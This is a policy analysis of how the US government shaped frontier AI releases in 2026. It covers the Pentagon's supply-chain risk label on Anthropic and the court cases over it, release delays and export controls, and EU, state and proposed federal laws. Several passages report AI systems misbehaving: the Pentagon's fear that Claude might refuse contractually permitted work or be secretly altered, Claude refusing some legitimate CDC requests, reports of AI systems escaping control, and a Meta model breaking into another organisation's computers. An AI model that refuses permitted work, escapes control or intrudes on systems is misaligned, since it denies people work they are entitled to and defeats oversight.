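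Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban meant that a firm that sold boots to the army could no longer use Claude, even to write advertisements.

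### The case for the label

Congress created one version of this power in 2010 to let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on sensitive systems. Officials typically apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court, Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it.

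Michael also weakened his own case when he emailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile company, to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | The 2010 law on Pentagon purchasing | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
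| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the label and Trump's ban | 8 April: left the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| View of the risk | Officials had no concrete reason to expect sabotage | The Pentagon had good reason to worry |

Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper notice or chance to reply, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

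The Washington judges were more willing to defer to the military. In April they refused to suspend the label, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

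Rao's remark would apply to any lab's model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others, so the issue was distrust of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

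A buyer needs little proof to stop dealing with a supplier it distrusts, but the supply-chain risk label should require better evidence because it also prevents other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about their position.

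On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small number to base a forecast on.

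For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The Washington ruling concerned only the 2018 law, so it did not revive Trump's wider ban or Hegseth's boycott. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight Judge Lin's decision.

### One government as customer, tester and regulator

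The Pentagon case was about how the military could use Claude, but it also matters for releases because the department that called Anthropic a threat has a say over the company's next models. Under the June executive order, the secretary of war acts through the NSA director, who decides what counts as a covered frontier model.

The other departments involved in reviewing models had cut ties with Anthropic too. According to Lin's order, the Treasury stopped using Claude and Homeland Security moved to block it on its networks. Both departments later helped set up the June review scheme. Offices in the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and imposed the export controls, removed Anthropic's products in early March. Officials in these departments may still judge a model fairly, but a lab that has offended one department has reason to worry about the others.

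No public evidence shows that the Pentagon dispute caused the recall of Fable 5, and Lin's ruling does not cover the export controls. Parts of the government also treated Anthropic differently. By April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation with the company. In September Michael wrote that the supply chain risk label still stood, a day after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke about Anthropic, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. These divisions give a lab little protection, because one department's approval may not bind another.

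Government customers can also want looser safeguards on a model while regulators want stricter ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but government lawyers later cited the refusals as a reason to distrust the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic because Fable 5's filters had failed to block something.

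A lab can meet both demands by giving trusted agencies a less restricted model. Under Katsas's reasoning, this is harder for a lab with a public moral position, because officials may suspect it of hiding further limits in the model. His opinion concerned secret changes, not disclosed safeguards, but a cautious lab might still say less about what its models should refuse to do.

### Speaking out and refusing work

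More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In a brief to the court, 38 people who work in AI warned that such penalties would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not give a clear answer.

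Anthropic kept criticising the government in public despite the penalties. But it is rich, and Lin had blocked the penalties within a month. A smaller lab might stay quiet to avoid similar treatment, and outsiders would never know what it had left unsaid. Even Anthropic negotiated over the export controls in June, and the only reported lawsuit against the controls came from another company.

A lab's power to forbid particular uses is limited even when the lab wins in court, because the government can turn to a competitor. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the protections in that deal as "safety theater". A lab's limit on surveillance protects the public only if other capable suppliers insist on it too or Congress makes it law.

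### Regulatory capture

Governments also depend on labs. Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery when an agency relies on companies for information, hires their former employees and gradually adopts their view of what is reasonable.

AI testing has several of these conditions. Labs choose whether to give officials models without safeguards, and after the June recall Anthropic promised computing power and technical staff for government tests. Both CAISI and UK AISI have hired people from leading labs. Microsoft is working with NIST on test methods, and Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with other companies. Each arrangement makes sense, because few people outside the labs know as much about the models. Together they could lead officials to look mainly for dangers the labs already recognise,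 and to avoid findings that might lead labs to withdraw access.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also commented on a draft of the framework for reviewing their own models. Companies often comment on draft rules, but critics and competitors can usually read the same draft and respond. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected that the public has "no visibility" into who is shaping the framework.

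The reported terms don't clearly favour the labs. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked for models as close as possible to launch, not early versions. This lets labs keep unfinished work private and leaves less time for major changes, but it also lets officials test something close to what customers will get.

Under another term, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit access by the lab's own employees. Labs use unreleased models in their own work, so they would lose a valuable tool for up to 30 days. An agency that served only the labs would be unlikely to ask for this, and would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

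A company could also try to turn the government against a competitor. Nothing public suggests that Amazon and the other companies that called officials before the recall of Fable 5 wanted a commercial advantage, but a secret process makes such a motive hard to detect. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, warns that regulatory capture could let only a few models through.

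### Smaller labs and open-weight developers

A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the framework in August 2026. Smaller labs complained that they could not see rules that might affect their market. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present national security risks, but the source said that officials had not clearly defined either term. A small lab therefore can't easily tell whether the framework will cover its next model, or plan a launch around a review.

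Most small labs will probably never need a review, because their models are well behind the leaders'. Reviews would become a problem for a small lab that caught up. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month and its only promising product is a new model. It would spend $10 million during a 30-day review before the model earned anything, whereas a large lab could rely on sales of its older models. The start-up would also be learning rules that its competitors had helped to write.

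Open-weight models appear to be exempt, so their developers don't have to wait. But the exemption could also lose them customers. A hospital choosing between two similar models might prefer the one the government had reviewed, even if the open model was just as safe. Nolan reports that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

Size and political access seem to have mattered more to the split between developers than whether their models were open or closed. Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open-weight models, attended the August briefing. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, although the United States could hardly make their developers give the models to the NSA.

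The White House could remove much of the disadvantage by publishing the definitions and the terms of the review and letting any developer apply.

### Should a lab decide alone?

Many people would not see a lab's loss of independence as a harm in itself. If a company releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, patients who never agreed to the risk may suffer, while the company keeps the profits from its other customers. Governments do not let drug companies alone decide whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. Amodei himself accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release.

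Supporters of the Pentagon extend this argument to military use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Hegseth made a similar point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding military matters.

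The argument is convincing for releases, because the danger falls on people outside the company. It is weaker for military use, because the Pentagon could still buy from others after Anthropic refused, though a refusal by every capable lab would matter more. The argument does not justify punishing criticism, which endangers nobody and can expose officials' mistakes.

Even for releases, the argument supports a government that follows known rules and gives reasons a court can check. In the Pentagon case, Lin found that officials had cited national security to punish a critic. A lab ordered to withdraw a model without explanation cannot easily tell whether officials have found a real danger or are punishing a critic again.

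## Has the timing of releases become political?

The timing of a release is political when a delay or an approval depends on something other than the model's risk, such as the company's standing with the president. A politician's involvement alone does not make it political. If Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would have delayed any equally dangerous model, whoever made it, his decision was about risk. A lab that cannot tell whether officials have found a danger or are punishing a critic also cannot tell whether the timing of its releases is political.

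Under this definition, a delay also counts as politicised if it happened only because an office had too few testers. Such a delay differs from favouritism because nobody meant to help or hurt a company, and more staff would solve the problem.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Officials may have delayed models in 2026 because they saw a real security danger, because they liked some companies better than others, or because they had no working procedure. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

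| | Security concern | Favour or hostility | Unprepared administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wait | The most dangerous, whoever makes them | Those of companies on bad terms with officials | Those that arrive while officials are alarmed or still arguing |
| How long they wait | Until testers finish or the lab repairs a fault | Until the company makes a concession | Until the offices involved agree |
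| Reasons officials give | Technical and consistent | Vague, or different for similar models | Different from one office or week to the next |
| What happens later | Similar models get similar treatment | The same companies keep waiting | Officials reverse decisions, and delays shrink once a procedure exists |

The explanations can also combine. A real danger may prompt officials to act, while a grudge decides how harshly they do it.

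### The record from June to December

The table lists major American releases in order, with the two delays from June at the top.

| Model | Release | Government action | Delay | Stated reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Export controls, 12 to 30 June | 18 days | Foreign military intelligence might get it | Commerce Department |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, selected partners | The same controls | 14 days for approved organisations, longer for others | The same | Commerce Department |
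| GPT-5.5-Cyber (update) | 22 June | No public objection | None known | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, about 20 companies; 9 July, everyone | Request to limit the launch | 13 days | Hacking ability | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations first | No hold reported | 27 days after OpenAI announced a pause | "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI |
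| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By 25 September, American organisations only | Request to keep new models from British testers | Unknown | Securing American systems first | Anthropic, coordinating with the government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back in late September | No hold reported | Unknown | Safety | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October, selected users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By 17 November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
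| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The dates in the last four rows come from posts such as *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Officials may have been involved in the releases marked "Unknown". Since August they have had an unpublished framework for reviewing models, so the government could review a model for a month without customers hearing about it.

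### The delays OpenAI chose

Some of the best evidence of a real danger comes from OpenAI's self-imposed delays. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, would reach its "critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown software flaws and develop attacks on them without human help. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and planned to test the model with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

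OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, having never given it to a model before. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that in tests Astra had found two unknown flaws and combined them. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking features for a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Two days later it released the model to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

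That was 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause, about twice the length of GPT-5.6's limited preview. The actual delay could be longer or shorter, because the company had not published a launch date. OpenAI's system card describes stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved versions and monitoring of its written reasoning. It also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

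In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to worries among the company's researchers.

A lab with strong competitors risks falling behind if it delays a release. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. OpenAI's willingness to wait therefore suggests that it took the danger seriously, although it may also have hoped to avoid another government request.

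Astra also complicates the security explanation. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that officials held back GPT-5.6 in June even though OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. Astra, which OpenAI rated as critical, reached its first customers in September, and neither Fried nor Axios reports a government hold. If officials had acted on risk alone, Astra should have faced at least as much resistance as GPT-5.6. They may have tested it privately in August, or decided that OpenAI's own pause was enough.

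### Did Anthropic get worse treatment?

Favouritism is most plausible in the case of Fable 5. Anthropic was suing the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain label when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models under threat of penalties. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, received a request rather than an order and kept about 20 customers. Officials also raised no public objection to GPT-5.5-Cyber, although it slightly outscored Mythos 5 on one hacking test.

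Alex Stamos, who led the open letter against the recall, told reporters that he had since reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and had not changed his mind.

Several facts suggest that favouritism is not the whole explanation. OpenAI was delayed despite its good relations with the administration, and the two companies' main delays differed by only five days. On 26 June, hours after OpenAI announced its limits, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest hacking model, according to AsiaOne. For a short time, both companies' best models were open only to customers the government had accepted.

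The Commerce Department then lifted its controls while the Pentagon dispute continued, and Anthropic had Fable 5.2 on sale by mid-November with the label still in force. Hostility in one department did not keep Anthropic's models off the market permanently. It could still have delayed Fable 5.2 by some days, but nobody outside the government and Anthropic knows how long the model spent in review.

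Anthropic's harsher treatment in June also has a possible non-political explanation. Officials stepped in after Fable 5 had launched but before GPT-5.6 had, and stopping a model that is already on sale means taking it away from its users.

On 5 August, Meta said that a model it had recently released had broken into another organisation's computer system. The Straits Times's short report mentions no government action against that model, but a single report cannot rule it out. If officials did nothing, it would be hard to explain their recall of Fable 5 over a demonstration as a response to risk.

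### A small office with a large task

In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) gives reasons to suspect the administration was unprepared. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy across the government. The office has 85 full-time employees, and Trump's budget would cut its funding by $3 million. Its director, Sean Cairncross, told senators before his confirmation that he had no technical background in cybersecurity.

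Cairncross does not seem to have led the response to Mythos. Frazier cites a Politico report that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, pushed for an executive order because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Neither man had advance notice when Trump called off the signing in May, and an industry representative called the whole process "a mess".

In an article published on 2 June, Frazier described the order as shelved, but Trump signed it the same day. Frazier also warned that the next major decision might depend on "squabbles among department heads". This warning deserves more weight than an explanation offered afterwards, because Frazier gave it before officials had delayed either model.

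Events later in June fit the warning fairly well. Different parts of the government dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in different ways, before officials had finished the framework for such reviews. But a shortage of staff and expertise did not necessarily cause any particular delay. Part of Frazier's account also relies on unnamed sources, who may have had their own quarrels with Cairncross.

### Thirty days in a fast market

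The government's 30 days for review come before a model's first limited launch, so they are most fairly compared with the time between a lab's launches of that kind. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 69 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after that. A full review would fill a little over 40% of either interval. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, it would have come only about 25 days after GPT-6 Astra.

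Google released models even faster. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, an average gap of at most 16 days. If all four had needed a full 30-day review, the government would have been reviewing about two Google models at any time. But some of the four may have fallen below the threshold for a covered model, and officials can finish a review early.

A lab can release as many models with a fixed-length review as without one, because delaying every model by 30 days leaves the gaps between releases unchanged. Unequal waits cause the competitive harm. A lab that waits 30 days while its rival waits five loses 25 days of sales to customers who want the best model available.

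Labs are more likely to face unequal waits when several models need the same few testers. Someone must then decide which model to test first, and the public part of the order has no rule for this. An official could move a favoured company's model to the front of the queue without formally delaying any other model, and the other labs might never find out.

### The dispute over British testers

In September, ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

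A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. In its announcement, the company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners quickly. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff lacked access. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request, and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters.

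The security reason makes some sense. If a new model can find flaws in American networks, fixing them before more people get the model reduces the risk of a leak. But British testers make the models safer by finding weaknesses that the labs can fix. Neither Stan nor Reuters reports a British tester leaking or misusing a model.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the American review lasts 30 days and the British one 21, running them one after the other takes 51 days, compared with 30 if they run at the same time. Because British testing is voluntary, a lab in a hurry might skip it.

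The nationality of the companies is a different kind of reason, because it has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. To that extent the request fits the definition of politicised timing, although it applied to both labs and so favoured neither. The claim that this was already the policy is also puzzling, since the labs should not then have needed a request. American and British testers examined models jointly in 2024, and officials have not published the rule that replaced that practice.

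On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the decision, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. Labs could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as a softer line on international safety work. It gives no reason for the change, and spokespeople for Trump and the two labs did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

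The policy was supposedly a standing one, but it lasted less than three weeks after becoming public. That looks more like poor coordination than a considered judgement of risk. Officials may have finished securing the systems they were worried about, but they did not announce that they had.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

The day after the Telegraph's report, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed what Reuters summarised as "coordination problems" with the department, and wanted the centre's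 leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. This is one of the few times the administration has itself pointed to disorganisation.

In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in an article carried by ABC News. Two former government officials said that a White House office, which the article does not name, would receive informal reports from the centre's staff. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The two accounts may describe the same change, but neither makes clear who now has the final say over the centre's findings.

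The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. It neither confirmed nor denied the reporting line.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope for such institutions was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

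The centre was never independent of the president, since he can dismiss the commerce secretary. The move matters because Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office also made the request about British testers. If testers report to the people who ask for delays, those people could press them to justify a delay they already want, or to quickly pass a model from a company they like. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the centre says nothing publicly about American models.

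The centre's latest name, CAISSI, also reflects Trump's tastes, since it includes his preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The new name does not change what the testers can do, but adopting the president's vocabulary may make it harder for the centre to convince foreign governments and his opponents that its findings are neutral.

### The Super Intelligence Force and Trump's statements

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Reuters says his job is to coordinate efforts to keep the American lead in AI. On 9 October, the force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, a firmer demand than anything in the voluntary accord of late September.

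Clayton could reduce the confusion by settling disputes between departments. But labs already had to deal with the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices, and he could just as easily become one more person to satisfy. Reuters does not mention him having any power to approve or delay a release.

The president's statements have given labs little to plan around. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked leading labs for "tremendous self-policing", though his administration has not explained how it will check on them. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that his government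 opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

These positions do not flatly contradict one another, since a person can dismiss the idea that AI will wipe out humanity and still worry about hackers, or accept guardrails while opposing strict laws. But the statements are a poor guide to what officials did. The harshest action of the year, the recall of Fable 5, came in June, only weeks after Trump refused to sign the draft order.

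The friendlier talk about safety in the autumn also coincided with growing public anxiety and the midterm election campaign. An electoral motive is therefore plausible, but no known release date depended on it.

### What so few cases can settle

Real security concern and poor preparation together explain the record better than favouritism does. Concern about hacking explains why officials chose Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's later decisions about Astra show that a lab could share that concern. Poor preparation explains the different methods, the missing criteria and the reversal over Britain. Favouritism may have made the Fable 5 recall harsher, but it does not explain why OpenAI had to wait too.

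The evidence for this judgement is thin. Suppose that favouritism would always lead officials to treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, and that without it each company would be equally likely to get the harsher treatment. A single case in which Anthropic is treated more harshly is then twice as likely with favouritism as without it. Someone who began with even odds of favouritism would move to two to one, a probability of 67%. Five independent comparisons with the same result would raise the odds to 32 to one, but there is only one clear comparison from 2026.

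Even that comparison is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look, because one model was already on sale and the other was not. The cases also weren't independent, since OpenAI negotiated over GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The public knows mainly about delays that a lab or an official chose to reveal, so undisclosed approvals and holds are missing from the record.

The administration could supply much of the missing evidence without helping hackers. After each general release, it could publish when the lab submitted the model, when officials finished with it, and any change they requested to the launch date. After a dozen releases, outsiders could check whether companies on bad terms with the White House had waited longer than others with comparable models.

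## What do laws require before release, and what would new ones add?

Much of the confusion over release dates in 2026 came from the lack of a published American rule. Europe and California have published rules, but these mainly require labs to provide information and leave the release decision to the lab. Proposals in Washington would also let the government stop a dangerous model, but differ on how easily it could do so.

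### What a lab must send to Brussels

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to do serious harm across the European market. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Labs have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

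A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The lab must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details that the Act leaves open. A lab that signs the Code sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it puts the model on the European market. In the report, the lab describes the model and its risks and explains why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The lab may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies a shorter one at launch.

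Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and other companies have signed it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Code and the Commission's guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but are the most authoritative interpretation of the Act until a court rules. A lab that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The AI Office has its strongest powers after a model goes on sale. It can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell the lab to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also require the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

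### What California and New York make labs publish

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before or at release, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments in the report and publish a framework that explains how it measures and reduces such risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger.

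The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a large lab. Anthropic supported the bill and said it and many other labs already did what the bill required. The law mainly prevents careful companies from quietly dropping these practices.

California's law does less to improve a careless company's work. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose published framework complies but describes the company's practices only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company write a better one.

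New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned labs from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that dropped the ban and followed California's approach. The amended law is stricter than California's about incidents, which labs must report within 72 hours, and it gives New York's Department of Financial Services some power to make rules. Bullock doubts that a financial regulator in New York can supervise Californian software companies as closely as the federal government could.

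Illinois has passed a third law, which adds independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that legislatures have repeatedly imposed the same four duties: to keep a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's dangerous abilities and reduce the risks.

### Telling a government and asking it

Suppose a lab is ready to launch a model on 1 March, but the official who handles its file is away until 15 March. Under the European or Californian rules, the lab can send or publish its report and launch on 1 March without waiting for a response. Under China's filing system, it has to wait until the official responds.

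The rules also determine who has to prove what. A lab that needs approval must persuade officials that its model is safe enough. If the lab only has to inform them, officials who want to stop the release must find a legal power to do so and show that the facts justify using it.

A duty to inform can still delay a launch. If the AI Office raised concerns the day before a release, the lab might well wait, because the Commission could later order a recall. But the lab would make that decision itself, and it could go ahead if it thought the concerns were mistaken.

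Some laws combine the two approaches. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. After that, they can complete the merger unless officials persuade a court to block it. Congress could treat frontier models the same way, giving officials time to test a model without letting them delay its release indefinitely by not responding.

### The FRONTIER Act

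The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the same day. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

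The bill adds duties as a company grows. The revenue and spending figures below cover three years:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report before or at release, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also register with the Commerce Department, publish a framework and hire an auditor every year |
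| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed evaluator to assess its safety work continuously |

Registration identifies the company and its owners. A registered lab does not need permission for each model, so the bill's requirements up to this point only keep the government informed.

The evaluators would be private organisations licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, who would first check their methods and their independence from the industry. They would report at least every six months on whether the benefits of the lab's models outweigh the catastrophic risks. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

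Licensing matters because a lab can otherwise look for a lenient evaluator. In Illinois, where labs will choose and pay their own auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. Fear of a lawsuit would be the main thing stopping a lab from hiring an auditor who approves everything. The FRONTIER Act removes most of that fear by protecting licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The quality of their work would depend heavily on how carefully the under secretary issued and revoked licences.

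Section 8 of the bill departs furthest from the state laws. It allows the secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

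An order would go through several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the lab a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect and lasts up to 45 days. It must give its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
3. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. The department has to show the lab the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order ends seven days after the decision, or after 45 days in all if that comes sooner.
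4. The secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.
5. The lab can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the D.C. Circuit. The district court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

A lab could therefore lose a model for 135 days before the secretary needed to renew anything. The secretary could also choose the officer who runs the hearing, so the department would be judging its own order. Courts normally could not review a provisional order until a final one existed. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself is unconstitutional, but a lab that thought the secretary was punishing it for criticism would probably have to wait.

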